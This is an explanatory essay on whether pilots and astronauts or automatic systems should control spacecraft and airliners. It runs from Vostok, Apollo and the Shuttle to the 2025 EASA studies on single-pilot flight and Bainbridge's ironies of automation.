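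The pilots readily blamed rocket engineers, as Ponomareva found during her own training. She noticed that the yaw and roll movements on Vostok's hand controller were arranged differently from those on an aircraft's, and her colleagues told her this was because "artillerymen" had built it. In fact, aviation specialists had developed it, and they had rearranged the movements because a cosmonaut sat in a different position from an aircraft pilot.

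The medical explanation for automation is that nobody knew whether a person could think and work in orbit. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did raise this concern at a meeting nine days before Gagarin's flight, and Korolev had to give his personal assurances. But the doctors weren't asking for automation. The leading physician wanted Gagarin to do more, while Korolev wanted him to look at the equipment and touch none of the controls.

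Gerovitch puts more weight on a promise that the spacecraft could double as a spy satellite. In 1958, Korolev's bureau was choosing between an automatic reconnaissance satellite, which the military wanted, and a crewed spacecraft. Konstantin Feoktistov, who led the group that wanted the crewed spacecraft, submitted his design as a reconnaissance satellite proposal, promising that it could also fly automatically and bring a set of cameras back to Earth. Some officials noticed that the design included a voice radio and asked whether the cameras were going to talk over it, but Feoktistov got his approval. Because the spacecraft had to work as a satellite, it had to be fully automatic, regardless of what anyone thought of pilots.

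### A manual control behind a lock

Korolev's bureau had finished designing Vostok's automatic control system by early 1960, and it started on a manual one only after that. Gerovitch concludes that the real puzzle is why Vostok had manual control at all. The manual system served as a backup and gave the spacecraft more opportunities for a controlled descent, but in his account its most important purpose was psychological. Boris Raushenbakh, whose department designed the controls, said cosmonauts had to be convinced they could get home even if the automatic system and the ground equipment both failed.

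The designers gave Gagarin a manual system to keep him calm, but blocked it with a digital lock in case he lost his mental balance and did some damage. They debated whether to tell him the combination or radio it to him in an emergency, and settled on putting it in a sealed envelope on board. Before the launch, two people separately told him the combination anyway, so that he wouldn't lose time opening the envelope.

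Giving cosmonauts controls to reassure them doesn't fit neatly under safety or prestige. Keeping a cosmonaut calm makes a flight safer, because a panicking one is a danger. But reassurance can't justify putting a person on board in the first place, since an empty spacecraft has nobody to reassure. A dummy control would also reassure a cosmonaut who believed it worked. Vostok's control was real, and the crew of Voskhod 2, a modified Vostok, later depended on manual control to get home.

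### The Air Force and Korolev's bureau

In the Soviet Union, the amount of automation also affected who got to fly. The Air Force selected and trained the cosmonauts, while Korolev's bureau designed the spacecraft. The Air Force would keep its monopoly on crews if spaceflight required a pilot's skills, but if automation made flying easier, the bureau could send up its own engineers after shorter training.

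Soviet pilots and engineers disagreed about whether cosmonauts needed piloting skills. In May 1961, Gagarin wrote to the chief marshal of aviation that only pilots were capable of spaceflight. Boris Chertok, the bureau's leading control designer, thought a spacecraft was much easier to control than an aircraft because there was always time to think. Feoktistov drew up a chart comparing the two professions to show that a cosmonaut didn't need piloting skills. Kamanin, the Air Force general who oversaw cosmonaut training, concluded from the same chart that a cosmonaut did need them.

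In 1966, Korolev's successor, Vasilii Mishin, set up the bureau's own cosmonaut group and threatened that only engineers and scientists would fly. The two sides eventually agreed on a typical crew for the new Soyuz spacecraft: a military pilot in command, a civilian engineer, and a researcher who would alternately be military and civilian. He later cut back the pilot's duties on the planned Soviet lunar lander. Gerovitch suggests Mishin may have done this partly to help his engineers, who had less training, compete with the military pilots for the mission.

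Ground controllers also had an interest in who held control. A cosmonaut needed mission control's permission for any critical action, roughly the reverse of NASA's proposal that ground commands should need the pilot's agreement. Gerovitch thinks the division of power between crews and ground controllers mattered more than the division of work between people and machines.

Kamanin made the prestige argument in its purest form in his private diary in December 1968, after Apollo 8 had flown around the Moon. Gerovitch's chapter quotes him as writing that automatic systems could be a hundred times more perfect than people and still never replace them, above all in the space race. He allowed that people might one day fly on fully automatic ships, once communism had triumphed over the whole planet. Improving the machines could not have refuted this argument, because it did not depend on how well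 they worked.

### Who should dock a Soyuz?

Docking, in which one spacecraft joins another in orbit, became the main test of these positions. Gerovitch describes several attempts that he picked because they caused disputes, so they don't show how often each method worked.

| Flight | In control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 3, October 1968 | Cosmonaut | He misread the target's indicators and did not reach it |
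| Soyuz 4 and 5, January 1969 | Cosmonaut, after 800 simulated dockings | Docked |
| Soyuz 7 and 8, October 1969 | Automatic system | It failed with the ships about 1,000 meters apart, and they drifted to 3,000 meters while the crews waited for permission to steer |
| Soyuz 15, August 1974 | Automatic system | It misjudged the distance and flew dangerously close to a space station twice |
| Soyuz 25, October 1977 | Cosmonauts | They failed to recognize the docking port from an unfamiliar angle |

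After Soyuz 15, engineers said the crew should have noticed the malfunction and taken over at once. Training officials answered that nobody had prepared the crew for that kind of failure. The timing was awkward because a Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo the following year, and NASA had asked for an explanation. By blaming the two cosmonauts for not switching off the faulty system, the authorities protected the spacecraft's reputation. They reprimanded both men and never let them fly again.

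Afterwards, the rules changed so that cosmonauts took over for the last 200 to 300 meters of each approach. After Soyuz 25, planners made automatic docking the normal method again, with the crew as backup. Each change was a response to a single embarrassing failure, and one failure is very weak evidence of which method fails more often.

### The pilots' safety case

Pilots had a safety case for manual control as well as professional pride. Ponomareva argues that no automatic system is perfectly reliable, so a person will eventually have to act after one fails, and a cosmonaut who has only watched the equipment will be badly prepared to do so. She thinks practice on the ground is not enough and that crews need to do some of the flying on real missions. On this view, steering by hand when nothing is wrong can be a safety measure, even if it looks like showing off.

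The first crewed flight of Soyuz, in April 1967, gave her some support. Vladimir Komarov had to cut the mission short after several pieces of equipment failed, and he turned the spacecraft to the right attitude by hand, using a method worked out during the flight. Then the automatic parachute release failed. Komarov had no manual override, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. According to Gerovitch, Gagarin asked the leading control designer what they could have done without a human on board, and complained that the designers still didn't trust cosmonauts.

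Ponomareva also blames the long effort to automate docking for the Soviet Union falling behind in the late 1960s. She overstates the evidence when she writes that none of the first test dockings succeeded. Two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft docked automatically in October 1967, and by January 1969 a minister was pressing Mishin to use the automatic system because it had proved itself. The unreliability of machines also doesn't show that people should do most of the flying, since people are unreliable too. Her point about practice is stronger because it holds even if the machine is usually better.

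### Landing on the Moon, step by step

The Apollo lunar lander is the best case for judging whether astronauts were given controls for safety or for prestige, because its commander could choose between automatic and manual landings. According to NASA, the lander's software divided the descent into separate programs.

In the braking phase, program P63, the computer steered the lander and controlled its engine as it slowed down from orbital speed. The approach phase, P64, began at a point called high gate, where the lander tilted forward so that the crew could see the ground ahead. The computer displayed a number, and the commander looked past the matching mark on the window to see where the lander was heading. The commander could move the target by nudging the hand controller, and the computer would then fly to the new spot. At low gate, closer to the ground, the commander decided whether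 to let the computer finish the landing. There were three ways to do so:

| Program | Steering | Engine thrust |
|---|---|---|
| P65 | Computer | Computer |
| P66 | Commander | Computer, to hold the descent rate the commander sets |
| P67 | Commander | Commander |

In P66, the halfway mode, the commander tilted the lander with a hand controller and changed its rate of descent by one foot per second with each click of a switch, according to Eyles, who helped write the landing software. If the lander was descending at five feet per second and the commander clicked twice to slow it, the computer adjusted the thrust until the rate was three. The commander was in the outer loop and the computer ran the inner ones, as when a pilot uses an autopilot. Spitzmiller notes that people described the landings as manual although the computer was, in this sense, flying.

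P65, the automatic landing program, still left the crew to stop the engine. On NASA's Apollo 12 checklist, they do this by pressing a button after a light comes on when the lander is 5.6 feet up.

According to Mindell's *Digital Apollo*, the commander took over before touchdown in all six landings, so no crew used P65, the automatic landing program, all the way to the ground.

Early in Apollo 11's approach phase, its commander, Armstrong, switched from automatic to manual control, checked that the lander responded in pitch and roll, and switched back, according to History Moments (2011). He took over again when he saw that the automatic descent would end in a field of boulders around a large crater. Using P66, he slowed the descent and flew past the boulders to a clearer area.

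### Who dealt with the Apollo 11 alarms?

The computer had raised five alarms before Armstrong saw the boulders. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory (1969), which had designed the computer, listed when they occurred in *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms*, a letter to NASA two weeks after the landing. The first came 316 seconds after the engine began the descent and the second 40 seconds later, both during the braking phase. The other three came within 42 seconds of each other during the approach.

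The alarms meant that the computer had more work than it had time for. A fault in its connection to the rendezvous radar, which the crew did not need for landing, was flooding it with signals and taking up about 13 percent of its time, according to *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004). The software restarted with each alarm. MIT's programmers had designed it to then drop the less important jobs and resume the essential ones where they had left off, so the lander stayed under control.

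The crew didn't know what the alarms meant. In their account of the flight in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, Michael Collins, orbiting overhead, was still looking up the number in his checklist when Houston told them to continue. They credit a man on the ground, who knew his job, with preventing a possible abort. That man was Steve Bales, the guidance officer, who relied on advice from Jack Garman, a software specialist. Even Eyles (1989), who knew the software, recalls that his mind "screamed for an abort" when he heard of the first alarm.

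So people did help to save the landing, but Armstrong's flying had nothing to do with solving the computer problem. People soon confused his flying with the response to the alarms. The publisher's description of *Digital Apollo* says Armstrong took control in response to the alarm. Armstrong gave a different reason by radio from the lunar surface. In the transcript published by the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal, he told Houston that the automatic targeting was taking them into a crater the size of a football field, and he had to fly over the rocks to find a good spot. The alarms did make this harder. *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, reports that they kept the crew looking at their instruments when they should have been choosing a landing site. By the time they could look outside, they were only 600 meters up.

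Afterwards, people explained what had happened in ways that suited them. According to Mindell, the press reported a bug in the program, while MIT's engineers blamed the overload on the astronauts, who had left some equipment running. Others could blame the written procedures, which didn't include a step for turning it off. NASA presented the landing as a skilled human's victory over fallible automation. That account leaves out the people in Houston and the restarts, which were automation working as designed.

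### Why every commander took over

Armstrong had a good safety reason to fly manually. The lander's radar measured height and speed but couldn't detect boulders, so even a perfectly working computer would have flown into them. Someone had to see the rocks to avoid them, but manual flying wasn't strictly necessary, because a commander could also move the computer's target. But Armstrong was low and short of time when he first got a proper look outside, and flying manually in P66 let him slow down and keep searching for a place to land.

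It is less likely that all six commanders faced an emergency like his. If the automatic system would have landed in a dangerous spot half of the time, and commanders had taken over only in those cases, the chance of six takeovers in six landings would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Even at 80 percent, the chance would have been only about one in four. The commanders were probably following a habit, or a preference they had formed before launch.

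Commanders who habitually took over could still have been doing it for safety. Nobody had ever landed on the Moon with P65, and a pilot who waited for it to go wrong might have had only seconds left to respond. A commander who was going to steer at all was better off starting early, with time to get the feel of the lander. Eyles also found that the automatic throttle control on Apollo 11 had been only marginally stable, so the engine's thrust fluctuated wildly during the descent. That was a good reason not to trust the automatic landing too far, though P66 also left the throttle under the computer's control.

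Manual landing also added risk. To practice it, the astronauts flew a jet-powered trainer, nicknamed the flying bedstead, that imitated the Moon's weaker gravity. Three of these trainers crashed, and one nearly killed Armstrong. NASA wanted to stop using them, but Armstrong insisted on keeping them after he came back from the Moon, because nothing else was so close to the real landing. He had little left to prove by then, so his opinion is better evidence of what the job needed.

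Pride is harder to prove as a motive. Mindell observes that manual landings let NASA and the public see the flights as a human accomplishment, and NASA's account of the alarms shows that the agency valued this. This doesn't mean that any commander took the controls for that reason. They were all experienced pilots who had trained for the landing for months and had good reasons, selfish or not, to trust their own flying.

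Apollo's lander could not detect and avoid rocks as well as a person could. If it had been able to, the safety case for steering by hand would have been much weaker, but a pilot's wish to land on the Moon personally would have been just as strong.

### The Shuttle and Buran

The Space Shuttle, NASA's next spacecraft, had wings and landed on a runway, which Mindell sees as a victory for the pilots after they lost the fight to fly rockets from the launchpad. The pilots still flew little of the return from orbit. Joe Engle, who had flown the X-15, was the only one to steer by hand all the way from re-entry to the ground, on the second Shuttle flight in 1981. But every Shuttle that reached a runway landed under manual control.

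Mindell's chapter is inconsistent about whether the pilots had a choice. The text mentions automatic landing systems, while a photo caption says that the Shuttle couldn't fly without a human pilot. Both are partly right. The computers could steer the Shuttle down to the runway, but only the crew could lower the wheels and extend the probes that measured airspeed, because the switches for these weren't connected to the computers. From 2006, Shuttles carried a cable that could connect them, so that NASA could leave the crew of a damaged Shuttle on the space station and try to land it empty.

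Keeping those switches manual had a safety benefit, even though a cable was enough to replace them and they could look like a way of guaranteeing pilots a job. The crew could not raise the wheels again once they were down, and lowering them by accident during re-entry would have destroyed the Shuttle. Keeping the switch away from the computers removed one way for that to happen.

The Soviet Union's Buran, a similar vehicle, showed that a space plane could return from orbit and land without a pilot. On November 15, 1988, it took off with no one aboard, circled the Earth twice and landed automatically in a strong crosswind, within a few meters of the runway's center line.

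Buran showed that automatic landing was possible, and the Shuttle's designers could have had it if they had wanted it enough. But Buran flew only once, which is too little evidence to show that the computer was as safe as a pilot, or that pilots were unnecessary for safety. Shuttle pilots landed safely all 133 times. If a method has no failures in n attempts, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is a little over 2 percent for the Shuttle's pilots. Buran's single success is compatible with almost any failure rate.

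### Manual control on today's spacecraft

Automatic docking is now normal. Russia's Soyuz, SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner all approach the International Space Station under automatic control, and their crews can take over. When Crew Dragon first carried astronauts, in May 2020, Doug Hurley steered it by hand for a while to test the controls, then let it dock itself. Armstrong also tested his manual controls during his descent, but he then used them to land. Crew Dragon's astronauts have lost no public standing by letting the computer dock the spacecraft.

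Starliner's first flight with a crew, in June 2024, is the strongest recent case for keeping manual control. Five of its 28 small maneuvering thrusters stopped working as it approached the International Space Station. Butch Wilmore took control and held the spacecraft near the station, which gave controllers on the ground time to get four of the five working again. Starliner then docked automatically. With a few more failures, though, neither Wilmore nor the computer would have been able to steer.

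Engineers could not be sure that Starliner's thrusters would keep working on the trip home. Although Wilmore and his crewmate, Suni Williams, were experienced test pilots with manual controls, NASA was not comfortable with the risk and left them on the station. It sent Starliner back empty in September, and the spacecraft landed safely.

NASA still wants its crews to be able to fly their spacecraft. In the flight plan for Artemis II, the first crewed mission of its program to return people to the Moon, the astronauts steer the Orion spacecraft by hand around a spent rocket stage to find out how it handles. Under the 2017 edition of NASA's human-rating requirements, the rules for spacecraft that carry people, a crew must be able to control the flight path and attitude manually. This means being able to command any path the spacecraft's flight control system can fly, not just choosing from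 options the computer offers. The crew may give these commands through the flight control system, so Armstrong's P66 counts as manual control under this definition.

The requirement makes an exception for the climb through the atmosphere, where a wrong movement could break the rocket apart. Designers may omit manual control there if the structural and thermal margins are too small for it to help. The pilots never got their way on flying rockets from the launchpad, a question Armstrong raised in 1960.

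## Was a human cheaper than a machine, and what happened when that changed?

Schirra adjusted the partly blocked cooling valve of his spacesuit during his Mercury flight, but the job did not require a human. Boynton wrote that the temperature would "undoubtedly" have returned to normal if the valve had been automatic or controlled from the ground. Having Schirra on board let NASA leave out the equipment for automatic or ground control, which would have added considerable weight and complexity.

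This argument is only about cost. An automatic valve needs a temperature sensor, a circuit to compare the reading with a target, a motor to turn the valve, power for all three, and a spare if the job is important. A manual valve needs only a knob and an astronaut who can feel that the suit is too hot.

NASA made other savings of this kind. On Glenn's flight, the small parachute that steadies the capsule opened too early, and exhaustive tests failed to show why. For later flights, engineers had the astronaut release it by hand instead of using an air-pressure switch. Before Cooper's day-long flight, engineers removed one of the control units because it was heavy and used a lot of fuel. Cooper also let the spacecraft drift for long periods, as Carpenter and Schirra had done, which saved enough fuel and electricity to avoid a major redesign.

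### The weight of the pilot

The savings are real only if the astronaut is going anyway, because carrying a person requires extra equipment. Mercury's life-support system, as Boynton describes it, included two bottles of oxygen, separate cooling circuits for the suit and the cabin, a canister to absorb carbon dioxide, a device to separate water from the air, drinking water, food, survival gear, and a couch with restraints.

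Suppose a pilot can replace 20 automatic devices weighing 5 kilograms each, and the pilot and life support together weigh 300 kilograms. If the mission has to carry a person anyway, giving that person the work saves 100 kilograms. Otherwise, replacing the devices with a pilot adds a net 200 kilograms. Saving weight can therefore justify giving an astronaut more to do, but it is a poor reason for sending one.

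Boynton's larger claim, that machinery able to do a commander's whole job would be too heavy to be practical, has the same limitation. He was thinking of exploratory spacecraft, and he did not compare the weight of this machinery with that of a cabin and its occupant. For a simple enough job, the machine was already far lighter. Surveyor 1, which landed on the Moon without a crew in 1966, weighed about one ton at launch, while Apollo's lander weighed about 15 tons. Surveyor only had to land and send back pictures, whereas Apollo had to bring two people home, but the weight needed to bring people home is part of the weight of sending them.

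### A computer made by unskilled labor

People in aerospace turned the cost argument into a joke, which survives in several versions. Halacy (1962), in the popular introduction *Computers*, quotes Mundy Peale, president of Republic Aviation, addressing a committee on the future of manned aircraft. Peale had an interest in the survival of pilots because his company built fighters. He said pilots had nothing to worry about until someone built, "for $100 or less with unskilled labor", a computer the size of a grapefruit that ran on a tenth of a volt and stored 10,000 times as much as the largest computers of the day.

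The better-known version describes man as a "150-pound, nonlinear, all-purpose computer system" that unskilled labor can mass-produce. A blog post, *The Value of Man (…according to NASA in 1965)*, takes it from the book *Race Against the Machine*, which credits NASA. Historic Spacecraft's *Space Exploration Quotes* attributes a similar line to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, with no date or source. Peale's version is the best documented of the three because it has a named speaker, an occasion and a book from the time, though he may well have been repeating something he had heard.

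The joke is not very good accounting, because it counts the cost of producing a baby but not the cost of training a test pilot, and its 150 pounds leave out the pilot's oxygen. Peale's target is also out of date. A cheap phone now meets his limits on price and size, yet airlines still employ pilots. The computer was only one of the things a pilot replaced, and its price fell fastest.

### Did bigger rockets lead to more automation?

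If weight limits were why astronauts did work that machines could have done, a country with bigger rockets should have automated more. Soviet designers explained Vostok's automation this way, and the weights Gerovitch gives seem to fit. Vostok weighed about 4.5 tons, while the Americans could put only 1.3 to 1.8 tons into orbit at the time.

Chertok, a Soviet control designer who was no critic of automation, gave the best reply. He pointed to Gemini, the two-person American spacecraft that followed Mercury. It weighed 3.8 tons and carried fuel cells, a rendezvous radar, and a guidance system with a digital computer. Vostok was almost a ton heavier and Voskhod 2 almost two tons heavier, yet Chertok thought Gemini surpassed both "in all respects".

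The comparison with Vostok is a little unfair, because electronics improved a great deal between 1961 and 1965. Voskhod 2 is a fairer comparison, since it launched only five days before the first crewed Gemini. The Soviet designers had a larger weight allowance than the Americans but built less capable spacecraft.

Part of the reason is that equipment was unreliable, so engineers installed duplicates. If they need three copies of a unit to trust it, each automatic function weighs three times as much. One leading Soviet designer complained that the Americans relied on the human being "while we are installing heavy trunks of triple-redundancy automatics". Gemini's designers had a smaller weight allowance and used it for equipment that the crew could use. According to Boynton, manual control was the main or only mode for many of Gemini's systems.

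Automation also took time to develop. Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts' training, wrote in his diary in 1968 that trying to make Soyuz fully automatic had put the Soviet program two or three years behind. He was hardly neutral, but delay also belongs in the comparison between human and machine, and neither the designers' explanation nor Chertok's reply includes it.

### Why Apollo's crews did not repair their computer

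Apollo's engineers at first hoped that having a crew would let them build less redundancy into the guidance computer as well. A trip to the Moon and back takes more than a week, and in the early 1960s nobody could be sure that a computer with thousands of parts would last that long. The early plan was for the astronauts to carry spare modules, find the one that had failed and swap it. Without someone to make repairs, protecting the computer against any single failure would take something close to a second computer, while an astronaut might need only one spare of each kind of module.

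Mindell gives the decision a chapter of *Digital Apollo*, under the title "Reliability or Repair?". The answer depended on how often the computer was likely to fail. If failures strike at a constant average rate, then:

chance of surviving the mission = e^(−t/M)

Here t is the length of the mission and M is the average time between failures. On a 200-hour mission, a computer with an M of 2,000 hours has about a 90 percent chance of finishing without a failure, so about one mission in ten would need a repair. If M is 20,000 hours, the chance rises to 99 percent.

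Making equipment repairable can also make it less reliable. Modules that an astronaut can pull out need connectors, which can work loose or corrode, and a case that opens can let in damp air. At M = 2,000 hours, repair might save almost one mission in ten, which would probably outweigh these risks. At 20,000 hours it can save at most one in a hundred, and the connectors could easily cause more failures than the astronaut fixes.

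Two things led Apollo's engineers to concentrate on making the computer reliable instead of planning for the crew to repair it in flight. Engineers at MIT built its logic from a single type of integrated circuit, which they could buy in large numbers and test rigorously. Then, in May 1963, moisture short-circuited the controls of Gordon Cooper's Mercury capsule. NASA decided to seal Apollo's electronics against damp, which meant the crew couldn't repair the computer in flight, so the engineers dropped the spare modules. If the computer failed, the crew still had other help, including navigation from the ground and a separate, simpler guidance system for getting the lander back to orbit.

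None of these computers broke down on an Apollo flight. Within a few years, better parts had made it no longer worthwhile to rely on a human for repairs. Nobody needed a machine that could do the repairs either, because the computers hardly ever broke.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

An airline, unlike a spacecraft designer, spends almost nothing extra to keep a pilot alive, because the cabin already has air and heat for the passengers. But it has to pay the pilot every year. If a crew member costs $100,000 a year and an aircraft in heavy use needs five people to fill one seat around the clock, that seat costs $500,000 a year, or $10 million over 20 years. A $1 million device that replaces those five people would pay for itself in two years.

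Around 1950, a large airliner on an ocean route could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The radio operator's job was the first to disappear. Long-distance messages had required a specialist in Morse code, but better voice radio let the pilots talk to the ground themselves. During the 1960s and 1970s, airlines replaced navigators with Doppler radar and then with inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position by measuring its accelerations.

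The flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel, electrical power and hydraulics, lasted longer. From 1948, US rules required one on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s the FAA dropped the weight limit and began judging each design by the crew's workload. It then certified the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. Some US airlines still flew the 737 with three because the pilots' union insisted.

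In each case, machines took over only some of the work. The two pilots took on the rest, such as making radio calls and typing routes into the navigation system. That was acceptable as long as they could keep up, and by 1980 manufacturers and unions disagreed about whether they could.

### The 1981 task force

The dispute came to a head over a longer version of the DC-9, which the FAA had just certified for two pilots, and the Boeing 757 and 767, which were still in development. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted a third crew member on each and threatened to stop work. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and the union agreed to accept its findings.

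The task force heard from manufacturers, airlines and unions, looked at how designers measured workload, and compared the accident records of jets with two and three people in the cockpit. Two-pilot jets had been flying for about 15 years by then, and the task force found no sign that a third person had made flights safer. In July it reported that the FAA had been right about the DC-9, that two pilots could safely fly the new Boeings, and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. Boeing had already begun building 767s with a flight engineer's station, and it changed them to a two-pilot cockpit.

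The accident comparison was reasonable but imperfect evidence, because nobody had randomly assigned crews of two and three to the same aircraft. The two-pilot jets mostly flew short routes, so they made more takeoffs and landings per hour, which should have made their record worse. But they were also simpler than the big long-distance jets.

Almost every large airliner built since the mid-1980s has had a two-pilot cockpit, and fatal accidents have become much rarer over the same period, so the union's worst fears were wrong. Removing the flight engineer didn't cause the improvement, though. Airlines also got more reliable engines, collision-avoidance systems, better terrain warnings, and better teamwork training for crews.

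Extra people have sometimes been worth having. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and cut all the hydraulic lines, which left the crew with no normal way to steer. The aircraft had a flight engineer, and an instructor pilot traveling as a passenger came forward to work the throttles. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing. Such cases are so rare that no airline would pay for a fourth pilot just to prepare for them, and it would be hard to argue from the accident figures that an airline should.

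### One pilot flying and one asleep

Manufacturers now want to reduce the crew again. Pilots' working hours are limited, so long flights carry extra pilots to let the crew take turns resting. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during part of the cruise while the other slept. A long flight might then need only two pilots. Single-pilot operations would go further, with one pilot in the cockpit from takeoff to landing.

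The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, paid for a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls, either while the other rests or for the whole flight, could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the first arrangement in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They listed situations that two pilots now handle together, from a call to air traffic control to a fire, and worked out what would change in each if one of them was resting. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at tiredness, boredom and waking up. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested normal flying and equipment failures. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, while current European guidance limits a pilot's nap in flight to 45 minutes.

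In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also reported being bored throughout.

Waking the other pilot doesn't help at once, because people are groggy after sleep. Earlier research suggests the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. It didn't worsen the simulator crews' performance, and they handled an engine fire as well as crews who had not been resting. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already up and in the cockpit when the fire began. Many pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, especially if that pilot was the captain.

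A pilot alone also has nobody to catch a mistake. In the A350 simulator, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only after the other pilot came back.

Illness is the most serious hazard because somebody has to notice it. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice a problem. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and they expected pilots to reject the more intrusive instruments, such as brain-wave sensors. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, though cargo flights have no flight attendants. If illness is equally likely to start at any moment, the average wait for the next check would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as the other pilot took.

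A sudden loss of cabin pressure could disable both pilots at once. At 35,000 feet, it leaves a person with about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The pilot in the cockpit has a mask within reach, but the sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and put one on in that time. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them and the pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for longer than that.

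Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the scheme is as safe as flying with two pilots. This is weaker than showing that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the new cockpit systems, so they couldn't judge how much those systems would help. Still, the manufacturers want to change a system that works, so it seems fair to expect them to supply the evidence.

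Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training and to get little back. Their analysis assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay as they are, so airlines could not drop their extra pilots. The saving that makes the scheme attractive depends on a second change in the rules, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was planning it.

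### One pilot for the whole flight

A companion study, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025), looked at flights with only one pilot on board. They relied on the literature, the findings on long flights, and the record of small aircraft, which single pilots already fly, and ran no new experiments.

In the US between 1980 and 1989, pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights it happened 51 times, and each time the other pilot landed safely. The two kinds of flight differ in other ways, but the second pilot almost certainly explains the difference in outcomes.

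Milder trouble is far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure is only rough, because the survey didn't define the term and many of the reports probably describe ordinary tiredness.

An aircraft with one pilot must be able to cope if that pilot collapses, even during takeoff. Rutten and colleagues concluded that the aircraft would need to complete or abandon the takeoff, choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. The airline would then be paying for both an almost fully autonomous aircraft and a pilot, whose remaining value would be in deciding how to handle unforeseen events.

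The alternatives also reduce the savings. A full-time assistant on the ground costs as much as a second pilot and is harder to talk to. An assistant shared between several aircraft is cheaper, but depends on a secure radio link and has to understand an unfamiliar emergency quickly. A flight attendant trained as a backup pilot would have to keep practicing.

### Weak automation or too few people?

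The two studies mix hazards that better equipment would fix with hazards that come from depending on one person.

| Hazard | Main cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work after a complicated failure | Weak automation | Systems that carry out checklists and calculations |
| No safe landing if the pilot collapses | Both | Automatic diversion and landing, or a second pilot |
| Nobody notices that the pilot is ill or asleep | One person | A second pilot awake in the cockpit, or a reliable detector |
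| Nobody catches a bad decision | One person | An independent check by a person or a machine |
| The second pilot is groggy | One person | A second pilot who is already awake |

Better automation of the kind in today's cockpits would help mostly with the first hazard, because it makes the pilot's work easier. A pilot with less to do is no less likely to fall ill and may be more likely to fall asleep. A machine that could fly the whole route and judge as well as a pilot would help much more, because the flight would no longer depend on one person staying well.

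Even that machine would not protect passengers from a pilot who meant harm and could switch it off. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and used the working autopilot to fly the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

### Manufacturers, unions and the regulator

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems would make up for the missing pilot. Airbus's stated aims for long flights include detecting drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping with system failures, guarding against error and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims are sensible and match most of the hazards in the study, but Rutten and colleagues note that manufacturers have not explained how they will achieve them.

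Pilots' unions oppose both schemes. ALPA campaigns under the slogan "Safety Starts with Two", and its European counterpart under "One Means None". Their members' jobs are at stake, as they were in 1981, when ALPA's safety case turned out to be weak. The case is stronger this time, because removing the flight engineer still left two pilots, who could check each other and take over if one fell ill. Going from two pilots to one removes both protections, and the good record of two-pilot crews is no evidence of how safe a single pilot would be.

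EU rules still require two pilots at the controls on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA has a rulemaking task to allow one pilot in cruise if safety is at least as good as today. It put the idea on hold after the studies came out in June 2025 (Gilbert, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*), which Dubois called a change of heart in *Daily Memo*. EASA now talks of a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness, and it wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights first that the new technology improves safety. Airlines would therefore have to buy the new automation and keep paying both pilots before they could save on salaries.

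## Can a human backup do the job when it is rarely needed?

Rutten and colleagues found that pilots were bored and tired when they flew alone with the autopilot on. Such pilots are mainly a backup, and a good autopilot seldom needs one. The pilots who saved X-15 and Mercury flights, by contrast, had spent weeks or months rehearsing for a particular flight. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation still relies on people to take over but makes them worse at it.

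### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which often include dealing with abnormal conditions. They also have to check that the automation is working and take over if it isn't.

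Taking over a process requires physical skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. People get all three from doing the job. A practiced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an unpracticed one overshoots and has to correct. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. A backup who has to take over suddenly has no time for that, and needs more skill than in normal operation because something has usually gone wrong.

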